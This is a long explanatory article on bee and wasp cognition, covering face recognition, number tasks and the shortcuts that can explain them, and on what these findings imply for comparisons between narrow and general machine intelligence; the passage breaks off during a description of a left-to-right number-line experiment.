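# What insect cognition shows about general intelligence: bees that recognise faces, count and use tools, and the distance from narrow to general machine intelligence

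## What do the bee experiments have to do with general intelligence?

Insect cognition is the study of how insects perceive, learn, remember and choose. Researchers favour honeybees and bumblebees, partly because a bee that has found sugar keeps coming back for more, and experimenters can use those trips to train it. A worker honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre and holds fewer than a million neurons.

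Biologists have widely taken a large brain as a mark of intelligence, a view based mostly on work with mammals and birds, according to *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*. Bees do not fit this view well. Chittka, Giurfa and Riffell (2019), in *The Mechanisms of Insect Cognition*, list tool use, face recognition, numerical competence and learning by observation among the findings that overturned older ideas about insect brains. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* describes a newer finding, from June 2026, in which bumblebees rolled a ball under an out-of-reach artificial flower and climbed onto it without being trained to do so. Olli Loukola, the study's senior author, cautioned, "We are not claiming that bees think like humans."

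### Two readings of the same results

Forming concepts and using tools once seemed limited to apes and a few other large-brained animals, but bees can do both with a million neurons. Some people conclude that general intelligence can't need much machinery either, and that computers, which already have plenty, must be close to it.

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, argue that bigger brains contain more copies of the same circuits, which adds precision, detail and storage. They doubt that these gains produce the qualitative jumps in behaviour that people associate with brain size. If they are right, much of the distance between a bee and a person might be a matter of quantity, which computer engineers are good at increasing. But Chittka and Niven also suspect that the way a brain's parts connect matters more than its size, and adding processors does not by itself produce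 the right connections.

A more modest version of the argument uses bees only to calibrate estimates of computation, so it does not require a bee to be generally intelligent. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines uses biological anchors, which are estimates of the computation a machine needs for a task, based on the brain of an animal that does it. Cotra anchored her forecast of transformative AI to the human brain. In support, she judged bees about as capable at visual tasks as computer vision models using a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor's *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*, posted under the name guicost, checked that claim on one task, learning to classify pictures from a handful of examples. Shor found bees and models roughly level in accuracy and moved her own forecast slightly earlier.

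Others see the same experiments as showing a collection of narrow skills. On this reading, each feat is one trick that some bees learned in one apparatus, and such tricks are common in animals and machines. Anatomy gives this reading some support. University of Arizona researchers who count insect neurons say that invertebrate neurons tend to be highly specialised, and that a small insect may have only one or a few for a given function (Stolte, 2021, *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*). A brain built like that could acquire many skills without having any general ability.

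Someone can doubt the step from bees to machines and still think highly of bees. A commenter under guicost's post objected that the picture classifier does one thing, while a bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and probably copes with a wider variety of images. A classifier that matches a bee's score on one task therefore still lacks most of the bee's abilities.

### What "narrow" and "general" mean

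Narrow competence is skill at one task, or one family of tasks, that does not carry over to unrelated ones. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve many unrelated problems, including ones the system was not built or evolved for. Both come in degrees, and a bee's intelligence could be much more general than a chess program's but much less general than a person's.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish how hard a task looks to people, how much machinery it needs, and how wide a range of tasks one system can learn. Addition, for example, looks hard because children take years to become reliable at it, but it needs very little machinery. guicost estimates that the computation in a human brain is a few quadrillion times what a desktop computer uses to add numbers. An adding circuit also can't learn to do anything else.

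How impressive a bee's feat seems depends on people's expectations. The feat does show that the task needs no more machinery than a bee's brain contains, but it tells us very little about the range of things a bee can learn. Measuring that range would mean testing how many unrelated things the same bee can learn. The famous results come from different individuals, in different laboratories and sometimes of different species, and each experiment trained its own animals on its own problem. The claim that "bees can count and use tools" therefore combines findings from separate studies rather than describing what any one bee has been shown to do.

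### How small is a bee's brain?

A worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020). Around 430,000 are in the optic lobes, which process vision, and around 340,000 are in the mushroom bodies, which store associations between stimuli and rewards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a honeybee has about one billion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that a human has 86 billion neurons and 1,000 trillion synapses. By these figures, the human brain has about a hundred thousand times as many neurons as the bee's and a million times as many synapses.

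The estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its fame suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that the data support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five elderly women's brains and got results that imply 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with bees, since anywhere in that range a person has roughly 75,000 to 120,000 times as many neurons as a bee.

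A bigger problem is that dividing a human's 86 billion neurons by a worker honeybee's 810,000 doesn't show how much smarter the human is. Drones, the male honeybees, have about 1,150,000 neurons, more than the foraging workers that solve the experimenters' puzzles, and a cockroach has about 1,200,000. Pfeffer and Wolf point out that large animals need extra neurons to serve larger eyes, skins and muscles, and they conclude that raw counts give little information about cognitive power.

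### A day in the life of a trained bee

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a honeybee can learn to choose the one of two patterns that matches a pattern it has just seen. Psychologists call this task matching to sample. The bee and scores in this example are imaginary, but researchers use each step of the procedure.

For *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) lured each honeybee from a feeder of weak sugar water onto a cotton bud soaked in a stronger solution, then carried her to the apparatus. Once she returned on her own, they marked her thorax with paint. Over several visits she learned to enter a Y-maze, a box with an entrance, a small decision chamber and two arms. A sliding door kept other bees out, which is an important precaution. In *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*, Giurfa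 (2021) criticises a bumblebee study that let the whole colony into the arena at once, because nobody could then tell which bees had learned anything or how many bees had made the recorded choices.

In training, the bee first passes a blue disc, the sample, at the entrance. In the decision chamber she sees blue at the end of one arm and yellow at the end of the other. She finds sugar solution if she lands on blue and bitter quinine if she lands on yellow. She drinks, flies home to unload, and returns. While she is away, the researcher wipes the surfaces with alcohol to remove any scent and may swap the sides. On her next visit the sample may be yellow, and then the sugar is at yellow. A bee that always chose blue, or always went left, would be right about half the time.

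Experimenters use quinine because bees do not always show what they can do when mistakes go unpunished. Avarguès-Weber, de Brito Sanchez and colleagues (2010), in *Aversive Reinforcement Improves Visual Discrimination Learning in Free-Flying Honeybees*, trained two groups of eight bees to tell very similar colours apart over 15 trials. Bees trained with quinine on the wrong colour later chose correctly 71 per cent of the time. Those trained with plain water there scored 45 per cent, no different from guessing. When the colours were easy to tell apart, both groups learned. Bees may therefore fail a test because the incentive is weak, not because the task is beyond them.

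Our bee gets five of her first ten choices right, which is chance level for two options. After sixty trials she is getting eight out of ten. She has probably learned, but a bee that picked arms at random would score eight or better in about 5 per cent of batches of ten. MaBouDi and colleagues ended training once a bee got eight right in any ten consecutive choices, after a minimum of twenty. This is a sensible stopping rule, but a guessing bee would also meet it if training went on long enough.

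The evidence therefore comes from a separate, unrewarded test. The researcher puts plain water at both options and records every choice for a couple of minutes. Without sugar, the bee cannot find the right option by smell or learn it during the test. She can lose interest, so the researcher runs a few rewarded refresher trials before the next test.

The most informative tests are transfer tests, which use stimuli absent from training. Our bee has trained only on colours. Now the sample is a grating of vertical black-and-white stripes, and the arms show vertical and horizontal stripes. Say she picks the vertical grating 14 times out of 20, or 70 per cent. A guessing bee would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so one bee's score is weak evidence. If ten bees averaged the same and each choice were independent, chance would produce a result at least that good less than once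 in ten million times. Choices by one bee are not fully independent, so the analyses in these papers account for which bee made each choice.

The score expected by chance depends on the number of options. It is 25 per cent in a maze with four choices and 50 per cent in a Y-maze, so a score of 60 per cent is much more impressive in the four-choice maze. In a Y-maze, 70 per cent is a reliable preference but far from mastery. A bee would average 70 per cent if she knew the answer on two trials in five and guessed on the rest, but also if she knew it nearly every time and sometimes inspected the other arm anyway.

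### Why a success rate cannot settle the matter

A deflationary explanation attributes clever-looking behaviour to a simpler process than the one first proposed. Transfer tests are designed to rule out the simplest such explanation, that the animal memorised which pictures were rewarded, but they do not rule out every other deflationary explanation.

MaBouDi and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that bees can pass a number test without relying on number. They rewarded 20 honeybees for choosing displays with more shapes, or with fewer, and then tested them on shapes they had never seen. The bees chose correctly 71 per cent of the time. That score alone doesn't show a grasp of number, because displays with more shapes also tended to have more total edge and finer alternation of light and dark. So the team made displays that held equal numbers of shapes but differed in those other properties.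 Bees relying on number would have shown no preference, but about two choices in three followed the other properties in the direction of the bee's training. When the team set number against those properties, the bees followed the properties. How far this finding extends is disputed. Giurfa, in a review published the same month, describes bees' sense of number as "proven".

Sometimes the shortcut is in the bees' behaviour rather than in the picture. In an earlier experiment on relative size, members of the same group found that their bees had switched midway through training to a win-stay/lose-switch strategy, repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing after one that had not. The final test scores had suggested that the bees knew "larger" from "smaller", and only the order of their individual choices revealed the simpler strategy.

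Experimenters guard against a shortcut by including trials on which the shortcut fails. In *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019), the correct choice was one item fewer than the sample. After a sample of three, the experimenters sometimes offered a choice between two items and one, so that a bee that chose the smallest number got quinine. Such trials help, but if a shortcut still works on 70 per cent of trials and the bees score 70 per cent, the score alone cannot rule it out.

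The simplest explanation of an insect's behaviour can also be wrong. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which ants learned to expect sugar at a distant spot and then came across a smaller drop on the way. They passed it and chose the far drop 69 per cent of the time, which the researchers interpreted as self-control. Habit alone doesn't explain the result, because it should also have led the ants past a near drop as large as the far one, and they chose that near drop 82 per cent of the time. It is harder to settle whether comparing a drop with a remembered one should be called self-control.

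The view that intelligence can arise in a small brain with few resources depends on bees having actually done the thing that looked intelligent. If a bee solved a number task by tracking edges, the result shows that a small brain can track edges, but not how much brain a concept of number requires. That alone would not show that bees have only narrow skills, however. Bees that find a workable strategy their trainers never intended, and change strategy partway through, are showing some flexibility.

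## Can bees recognise human faces?

People are so good at recognising faces that many neuroscientists believe the human brain has a region specialised for it. The usual candidate is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, which becomes more active when someone looks at a face. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, cannot recognise familiar faces even though their vision is otherwise fairly normal. Other researchers think faces are simply objects that everyone has practised recognising. They point out that the fusiform face area also becomes more active when birdwatchers look at birds and when car experts look at cars.

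Honeybees are useful in this dispute because human faces played no part in their evolution and they don't recognise one another by face. If a bee can learn to tell two people apart by their faces, the task doesn't need a brain that evolved for it.

### Five bees and a test made for people

In 2005 three researchers tested bees with black-and-white photographs from a psychological test of face recognition that people find fairly hard. They cropped out clothing and mounted four pictures at a time on an upright disc, two copies of a target face and two of a different face. Each picture had a small landing platform, with sugar solution at the target face and quinine at the other. The researchers kept moving the pictures around.

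The researchers started with an easy version of the task, in which seven bees had to choose between the target photograph and a crude drawing of a face. Two of them kept flying to the drawing's bold outlines, got mostly quinine, and stopped coming back. The published results describe only the other five. Leaving out the two bees is reasonable when testing whether any bee can do the task, but it means the scores don't represent an average bee.

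Next the researchers replaced the drawing with a photograph of a similar-looking person. The bees' accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, so learning to tell the target from a drawing had not helped them tell it from another face. They needed ten trips, with about ten choices per trip, to reach 80 per cent. In unrewarded tests they then chose the target more than 80 per cent of the time. They also preferred it to faces they had never seen, so they had learned something about the target and were not just avoiding the picture that tasted bitter. The researchers retested two of the bees two days later. One bee's accuracy had fallen from 94 to 79 per cent and the other's from 87 to 76, both still well above chance.

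When the researchers turned both photographs upside down, the bees did worse, as people do. The original report describes only a significant drop, although *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024), a review of how arthropods detect living things, says that the bees fell to chance. The original report's test statistic is the value you get when all five bees do worse. That would happen by luck about one time in 32, so the evidence is decent, but it comes from very few animals.

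### Is this what people do?

Three psychologists objected in a 2006 letter to the *Journal of Experimental Biology*. They accepted that bees could learn a picture of a face and pick it out from another picture, but not that people recognise faces this way, or that the finding had any bearing on whether the human brain has specialised regions. They argued that people automatically take in the spatial relations between features, and that volunteers who learn to see other kinds of object in this way need many more hours of practice than the bees had. They thought the bees had probably relied on particular features. They also pointed out that computer programs can recognise faces, and asked whether that should count as evidence about the human brain too.

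The target photograph in the experiment never changed, so a bee could succeed by learning one image. A person, by contrast, can recognise a friend despite new lighting, a new expression or a new haircut, and can pick that friend out from hundreds of other people they know.

The experiment's lead author replied that the experiment had not ruled out a specialised brain region in people, which might let them handle many faces quickly. He said it showed only that a small brain that had not evolved for the task could do some of it. The psychologists had also found it odd that bees might recognise people but not other bees. He answered that bees probably lack the facial markings needed to tell them apart.

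Much of this disagreement comes from the word "require" in the 2005 paper's conclusion that face recognition requires no specialised circuitry. The conclusion could mean that some animal can tell these photographs apart without such circuitry, for which the bees are good evidence, or that people recognise each other without it, for which the bees are hardly evidence at all. The guess in the letter about particular features was a separate matter that experiments could test.

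### Dots, bars and their arrangement

Configural processing means recognising a pattern by how its parts are arranged as well as by the parts themselves. Psychologists distinguish three levels. At the simplest, the viewer knows that the eyes go above the nose and the nose above the mouth. At the second, called holistic processing, the viewer combines the parts into a whole, which makes a single part hard to recognise by itself. At the most demanding level, the viewer notices small differences in the spacing between the parts.

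In 2010, a team that included one of the 2005 researchers tested bees on drawings with two dots for eyes, a short bar for a nose and a long bar for a mouth. Half the drawings had these parts arranged like a face, with varied spacing, and half had them scrambled. Six bees found sugar at the face-like drawings and six at the scrambled ones. Each bee saw five pairs of drawings in random order over 48 trials. When tested on a sixth pair, which was new to them, the bees chose correctly 71 per cent of the time.

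The team then tried to catch the bees using a shortcut:

- Face-like drawings are symmetrical, but so is an upside-down one. Bees trained on faces still preferred the upright version, and bees trained on scrambled drawings preferred the inverted one.
- The two dots at the top might have been enough. When the team swapped the nose and mouth and left the dots alone, bees trained on faces chose the correct arrangement 73 per cent of the time.
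- The bees might have tracked a drawing's centre of gravity or its mix of fine and coarse detail. So the team drew a rough face that was unlike the training faces in both respects, and the bees chose it over the swapped version 74 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence against the suggestion that bees learn only isolated features, at least for simple drawings. The same team trained 42 bees to tell photographs of two people apart, which they did 76 per cent of the time. The bees scored 69 per cent when shown only the hair and ears, and 60 per cent when shown only the eyes, nose and mouth. When the team cut the photographs into bands and shuffled them, the bees did no better than chance, although every feature was still there. The researchers concluded that bees reach the simplest level of configural processing. Their evidence on the holistic level was mixed, and they had none on the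 spacing between features.

In *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, Avarguès-Weber, d'Amaro and colleagues (2018) studied holistic processing in insects with two tests that psychologists use on people. They trained 12 honeybees and 12 common wasps (*Vespula vulgaris*) on a pair of photographs, one rewarded and one punished, and then changed the pictures.

| Choice offered | Honeybees correct | Common wasps correct |
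|---|---|---|
| Rewarded face, or punished face | 86% | 78% |
| Inner features of the rewarded face, or of the punished face | 60% | 60% |
| Rewarded face, or the same face with the punished face's inner features (part-whole test) | 86% | 85% |
| Rewarded inner features inside the punished face's outline, or the whole punished face (composite test) | 45% | 37% |

In each of the last three rows, only the inner features differ between the two options. Familiar surroundings raised the insects' scores by about 25 points, and the wrong surroundings removed their preference for the right features. The wasps even preferred the punished face, perhaps because they avoided the unfamiliar mixture. Insects that judged the inner features separately should have scored about the same in all three rows.

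People show similar effects with faces, but the part-whole result has a simpler explanation. The correct answer in that test was the training photograph itself, so an insect that had stored the photograph as a single image would recognise it but struggle with a fragment. That is holistic in a sense, but it isn't specific to faces. The team's other experiment supports the same explanation. They trained ten honeybees on large squares and diamonds built from small triangles, and the bees could no longer recognise the large shape when dots replaced the triangles, though six wasps still could. Even in the bees, the part-whole effect was weak. Restoring the familiar triangles raised their score only from 63 to 66 per cent, which could easily be chance.

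### Faces that turn

Matching a face to a stored image stops working when the head turns, because a front view and a side view of one person can differ more than the front views of two people. In *Insect Brains Use Image Interpolation Mechanisms to Recognise Rotated Objects*, Dyer and Vuong (2008) trained 84 honeybees to tell two similar faces apart. Different groups learned different views before being shown a new one.

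On faces turned by 30 degrees, bees that had learned only the front view scored 52 per cent, and bees that had learned only the 60-degree view scored 50 per cent. Bees that had learned both views scored 61 per cent. Dyer and Vuong call this interpolation. A face at 30 degrees looks somewhat like each of the stored views, and a simple network can add the two partial matches together. This works only between known views. Bees that had learned the front and 30-degree views did no better than guessing at 60 degrees, where pigeons and primates can still succeed.

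"Recognising a person" is a generous description of what the bees do. With enough training, they recognise certain photographs of faces. If they have learned two views of the same head, they also recognise views in between.

Nothing in these experiments requires a bee to know that it is looking at a face. The 2010 team described its pictures as "uncommon flowers", and bees learned to pick scrambled faces as well as proper ones when the scrambled ones were rewarded. De Agrò and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether untrained bees are attracted to face-like patterns, an attraction that might be a sign of an inborn face detector. Until someone finds such a detector, the most likely explanation is that the bees used the same pattern learning they use on flowers. The result still matters for the argument about small brains, because bees can tell these photographs apart without the large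 brain and dedicated region that the task seemed to require.

### A wasp that does recognise faces

Several queens of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* often found a nest together and settle their ranking by fighting. Their varied facial markings let them remember which queen is which. Sheehan and Tibbetts (2011), in *Specialized Face Learning Is Associated with Individual Recognition in Paper Wasps*, tested whether this wasp learns faces the same way it learns other pictures. They put each wasp in a T-shaped maze with an electrified floor, where one of two pictures marked the safe arm. They trained a separate group of 12 wasps on each type of picture and gave each wasp 40 trials.

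The wasps learned pairs of wasp faces faster and more accurately than pairs of simple high-contrast patterns, which ought to be easier for an insect's eyes. They were also slower to learn caterpillars, which they hunt, so familiarity doesn't explain the difference. Digitally removing the antennae from the faces, or rearranging the features, made learning harder. *Polistes metricus*, a close relative that usually nests alone, learned patterns and caterpillars as well as *P. fuscatus* but did no better than chance on the faces of its own species.

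The difference can even appear within one species. *P. fuscatus* wasps recognise individuals in Michigan but not in Pennsylvania. Pardo-Sanchez, Moon and Tibbetts (2025), in *Geographic differences in individual recognition linked with social but not nonsocial cognition*, found that the Michigan wasps learned faces while the Pennsylvania wasps did no better than chance. They found no reliable difference between the two populations in learning and remembering colours and odours, even though the training was nearly identical. This pattern is hard to explain if Michigan wasps are cleverer in general.

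De Agrò and colleagues describe recordings from *P. fuscatus* brains in which some neurons responded selectively to front-facing images of wasps, rather like the face cells of primates. The skill also depends on upbringing, since wasps isolated for their first week could not tell wasp faces apart. But it seems to need little extra brain tissue. According to *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, the visual regions of face-learning wasps are no larger than those of related species that don't learn faces.

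Holistic processing is a poor test for telling a face specialist from a general learner. *P. fuscatus* uses it on the faces of its own species, according to *Individual recognition is associated with holistic face processing in Polistes paper wasps*, but honeybees and common wasps gave similar results with photographs of people. Recognising a face when the head is turned is a better test. *Viewpoint-independent face recognition via extrapolation in paper wasps* (Tibbetts, Weise and colleagues, 2024) tested whether *P. fuscatus* could tell if two photographs showed the same wasp. The wasps matched a front view to one turned by 60 degrees about as well as they matched two front views, although they had never met the individuals shown. A follow-up, *Individual recognition is associated with viewpoint-independent face recognition in a species-specific way* (Tibbetts, Weise and colleagues, 2025),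 found that *Polistes dominula*, which uses faces only to judge a rival's fighting ability, could match front views but failed when one head was turned.

The comparison with honeybees is a little unfair, since these wasps had probably seen many live wasps from every side, while the bees had seen only flat pictures of people. This is less of a concern because, in the follow-up, *P. fuscatus* could also match turned faces of *P. dominula*, a species it had never encountered, though less accurately than faces of its own species.

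*P. fuscatus* recognises faces much better than the honeybee, but the honeybee's weaker performance is more interesting for understanding general intelligence. The wasp's skill is close to a narrow competence, since a population can lack it and still learn colours and odours normally. The honeybee had no such skill but slowly learned the photographs with whatever it uses to learn flowers. That is some evidence of general learning, although every task in these experiments was a choice between pictures for sugar.

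## Can bees count?

Someone who glances at three coins knows there are three without counting them. Psychologists call this subitizing, and it works for up to about four items. For larger sets, people can estimate or count, which means going through the items one by one and keeping a tally. Estimates get rougher as the sets get larger, so it is easy to see that 20 coins are more than 10 but hard to see that they are more than 19.

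Biologists who say bees have a sense of number usually mean that bees can tell groups apart by how many items they contain. Mirko Zanon, a neuroscientist at the University of Trento, says in an interview for Giusti's *The Math Skills of Honey Bess* (2026) that bees don't need to count to do this. Even this ability is hard to prove, because a bee can often pick the card with more shapes on it without noticing how many shapes there are.

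### Tents in a field

The first evidence came from navigation. In 1995, Lars Chittka and Karl Geiger trained honeybees to fly to a feeder 262.5 metres from their hive, past a row of yellow tents 3.5 metres high and 75 metres apart. The feeder stood between the third and fourth tents, so a bee could find it by flying the right distance or by stopping after the third tent. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2017), a review that Chittka co-wrote, describes what happened when the researchers moved the tents.

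In one test, the researchers put the tents closer together, so that the bees' usual flight distance now ended between the fourth and fifth tents. They left a feeder there and put another between the third and fourth. About three-quarters of the bees flew the usual distance, and the rest landed after the third tent.

Those bees probably weren't just stopping at the first feeder they met, because when the tents stood in their original places and the researchers added a feeder closer to the hive, all but one of the bees flew past it. Moving the tents clearly changed where some bees landed. Across the tests, 8 to 26 per cent of bees followed the number of tents, while most followed distance. Chittka and Geiger called this "proto-counting", since they hadn't tested whether the bees would count anything other than tents. A later team tracked individual bees by radar and found a similar minority.

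Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan got a clearer result in 2008. They trained bees to find food in a tunnel after passing a set number of yellow stripes, and changed the spacing every five minutes so that the bees couldn't rely on distance. The bees learned to search near the correct stripe, up to the fourth. They still did so when discs with less yellow on them replaced the stripes, so they weren't adding up the yellow they had seen. They also succeeded when baffles hid all but one landmark at a time, so they couldn't have judged the whole set at a glance, and something in the bee must have changed with each landmark it passed. This is the best evidence that bees do anything like counting.

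Bumblebees feeding from flowers with five nectaries usually leave after probing five, which also looks like counting. But when researchers built artificial flowers that gave a reward only twice, the bumblebees needed more than 1,000 trials to learn to leave after two or three probes. If they had a general ability to count, they should have needed fewer trials to change the stopping point from five to two.

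### Matching by number

Bees in a tunnel meet landmarks one after another. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* (2009), Gross, Pahl and colleagues tested whether bees can also judge the number of items in a picture. They trained about 20 honeybees on a matching-to-sample task. Each bee passed a pattern of two or three blue dots at the entrance, flew down a one-metre tunnel, and then chose between a pattern of two dots and one of three. After three days the bees chose the matching pattern about 70 per cent of the time.

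At that stage the sample and the correct choice were identical, so the bees could have been matching pictures. The researchers then scattered the dots differently on every card. The bees were right 79 per cent of the time when the sample had two dots and 70 per cent when it had three. They also matched yellow stars, and could match three blue dots to three yellow lemons. In some tests the sample and the wrong answer shared an object, such as a purple flower, but most bees were not misled. The bees still succeeded when the two choices had the same area of colour and, in another test, the same length of edge.

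The bees might have smelled the sugar, which stayed behind the correct card during most of these tests. The team therefore trained another group and tested it in clean mazes without sugar. These bees scored 78 per cent with three dots and 74 per cent with two.

Bees trained to match the number of items in a sample picked three over four when shown three, although they had never trained on four. When shown four, they could not reliably pick four over three. These results only partly support the common summary that bees can tell three from four, because a bee that could see the difference and had learned to match numbers should have managed both. A preference for the familiar number, three, might explain the results, since it would help when the sample was three and hurt when it was four.

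The bees also failed at four against five, five against six, and four against six. The last failure matters most because four against six has the same ratio as two against three, so a rough estimate of quantity or a comparison of total edge or area should work about equally well on both pairs. Gross and colleagues take the failure as a sign that their bees were using number. The failure also resembles a limit on human memory. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* (Gatto, Loukola and Agrillo, 2021) describes a proposed mental system that follows three or four individual objects at once, separate from the system for rough estimates.

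Four may not be a fixed limit, however. When Scarlett Howard and her colleagues later punished mistakes with quinine, which Gross and colleagues had not used, their bees learned to discriminate numbers above four. Without training, bees seem to pay little attention to number. Gatto and colleagues describe an experiment in which foraging honeybees chose between groups of artificial flowers in 13 different pairings. The bees preferred the larger group only when the smaller one was a single flower.

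### Zero, plus one and minus one

In 2018 Howard's group trained honeybees on cards with different numbers of black shapes, rewarding some bees for choosing the card with more shapes and others for choosing the card with fewer. When the researchers introduced a blank card, the bees trained to choose fewer preferred it, although it had never earned them sugar. These bees also found the choice easier when the other card had many shapes than when it had one. The researchers concluded that bees place zero at the bottom of a scale of numbers, an idea that young children find difficult.

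The arithmetic experiment followed a year later. A bee entering a Y-maze saw a sample of one to five shapes. If the shapes were blue, the correct choice was the card with one more shape, and if they were yellow, the card with one fewer. Fourteen bees each had 100 training trials. The researchers then tested them without rewards on samples of three, which had not appeared as samples in training. Average scores on the four tests ranged from 63 to 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

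A bee could get every trial right by choosing an option a little larger than the sample when the sample is blue and a little smaller when it is yellow. If one option is larger than the sample and the other smaller, the bee only has to learn that blue means "more" and yellow means "less". If both options are larger, as with four and five after a blue three, it has to pick the one closer to the sample. Whether to call this arithmetic is partly a matter of taste. It is impressive for a bee to learn, since it has to remember the sample and switch rules according to colour. But the same method works with any quantity that rises with the number of shapes, so the bee could be judging the total length of the shapes' edges instead of their number.

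In another experiment from 2019, Howard's group taught bees to associate one invented sign with two items and another with three. According to ScienceAlert, the bees were right 75 to 80 per cent of the time in training and 60 to 65 per cent in the tests. However, bees trained to match a sign to a number could not match a number to its sign, and bees trained in the opposite direction had the same problem. A child who knows what "3" means can do both. The bees' competence was narrow, because the link they had learned worked only in the task they were trained on.

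The psychologists Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer challenged this work in 2020. According to ScienceAlert, they suggested that the bees were matching patterns, and that their eyesight might be too poor to make out the pictures anyway. Howard's group defended its conclusions in a published reply. The disagreement was hard to settle by argument because nobody had shown that bees in this kind of experiment used anything other than number.

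### How a card gives the answer away

Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether a bee can tell one shape from four. The bee might choose the card with more black, so both cards have the same amount. One card has a single square 2 centimetres wide. The other has four squares, each 1 centimetre wide, at the corners of an imaginary square 4 centimetres across. These cards are invented, but real ones have the same problem.

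| Property | One large square | Four small squares |
|---|---|---|
| Total black area | 4 cm² | 4 cm² |
| Edge length | 8 cm | 16 cm |
| Convex hull | 4 cm² | 16 cm² |
| Changes between black and white along a line through the squares | 2 | 4 |

Edge length is the total length of all the outlines. The convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the shapes. The last row is a crude measure of spatial frequency, or how finely light and dark alternate. Researchers measure spatial frequency properly by breaking the picture down into waves of different widths and calculating how strong each one is.

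A bee could choose the four squares by following any of these three properties. The experimenter can make one of them equal in both images, but then another changes. If the small squares shrink until each is half a centimetre wide, their total edge falls to 8 centimetres and matches the large square's, but their total black area falls to 1 square centimetre, a quarter of the large square's. The convex hull is easier to control, since the experimenter can move the shapes closer together.

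MaBouDi and colleagues measured these properties in the cards from the 2018 zero experiment. Total black area was the same on every card. The number of shapes had a correlation of 0.93 with edge length, 0.92 with spatial frequency and 0.44 with convex hull, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A bee that chose cards by edge length could therefore have earned nearly all the sugar without any sense of number.

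Researchers can test whether a bee follows number or another property by showing it two images in which the one with more shapes has less of the other property. For example, one image could show three black squares, each 1 centimetre wide, close together in a row. The other could show two black bars, each 3 centimetres long and half a centimetre wide, far apart. Both images have 3 square centimetres of black, but the squares have 12 centimetres of edge and the bars have 14. The bars also have a larger convex hull. A bee that has learned to choose more shapes should pick the squares, while one that has learned to choose more edge should pick the bars.

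### The bees followed the edges

MaBouDi and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 20 honeybees that had scored 71 per cent with unfamiliar shapes. The bees chose between a set of three shapes and a set of two that had more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. Bees choosing by number should have scored well above 50 per cent, but these scored 36.7 per cent. The results were similar for bees trained to choose more and bees trained to choose fewer, and for bees in Finland and bees in China.

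The bees may have noticed number but given it less weight than the other properties. A comparison with another test suggests that any such weight was small. The bees followed the other properties on 67.5 per cent of choices when both cards had the same number of shapes, and on 63.3 per cent when choosing by number would have meant picking the other card. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different cards.

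This is strong evidence about what these bees had learned from these cards, but weaker evidence about what bees can perceive, because number and the other properties always indicated the same card during training. Nothing encouraged the bees to use number rather than another property. The researchers say they are not suggesting that every study of animal number is wrong.

They also wanted to know how little machinery the task needs, so they built a model with nine simulated neurons. Seven are sensory neurons that respond to the spatial frequency of a card, which the model places on a scale from 0 to 6. Each has a preferred value and fires fastest when the card is close to it. Apart from some random noise, the firing rate in spikes per second is

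rate = 50 + 200 × exp(−(s − f)² / 12.5)

where s is the card's spatial frequency and f is the neuron's preferred value. A neuron that prefers 4 fires 250 times a second at a card with a value of 4, and about 147 times a second at a card with a value of 1.

All seven send signals to a decision neuron, which multiplies each signal by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. The ninth neuron signals when a choice has led to sugar or quinine. After each of these signals, the weights shift to widen the gap between the decision neuron's responses to the rewarded and punished cards. If the busier card always has the sugar, the neurons that respond most to high frequencies gain influence and the others lose it. The model then chooses whichever card produces the stronger response.

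After this training, the model chose correctly with unfamiliar shapes and with more shapes than it had trained on. It also ranked the blank card lowest, although nothing in the model represents zero. A blank card has no alternation of light and dark, so its spatial frequency is zero, as are its edge length and convex hull. The model therefore reproduced the main results of the 2018 experiment without representing number.

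A model that matches a bee's scores doesn't prove that the bee works the same way. These simulations also covered only choices between more and fewer, not matching by number or adding and subtracting. Still, they greatly weaken the claim about zero, because an animal that had learned to choose the plainer picture would also prefer a blank card after training on "fewer".

The same group had found different behaviour in bumblebees. In *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues showed trained bumblebees ten cards at once, including pairs with the same number of shapes but different amounts of edge. The bees chose equally between such pairs, and the other properties didn't affect their choices either. They seemed to inspect the shapes one by one. Vasas and Chittka (2018) found in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy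 Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* that a simulated circuit of only four neurons can count from that kind of inspection. The bumblebees might have measured how long the inspection took instead of counting. But they weren't following edges, so the honeybees' reliance on edges can't be a fixed feature of how all bees see.

### Small on the left, large on the right

Giurfa, Marcout and colleagues (2022), in *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, looked for a sense of number in a different way. Many people associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Over 30 visits, the researchers trained honeybees to find sugar at a card with three shapes, hung in the middle of a wall. They then replaced it with two new cards, one on the left and one on the right. These were mirror images with the same number of shapes, so the bees could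 not choose between them by quantity.

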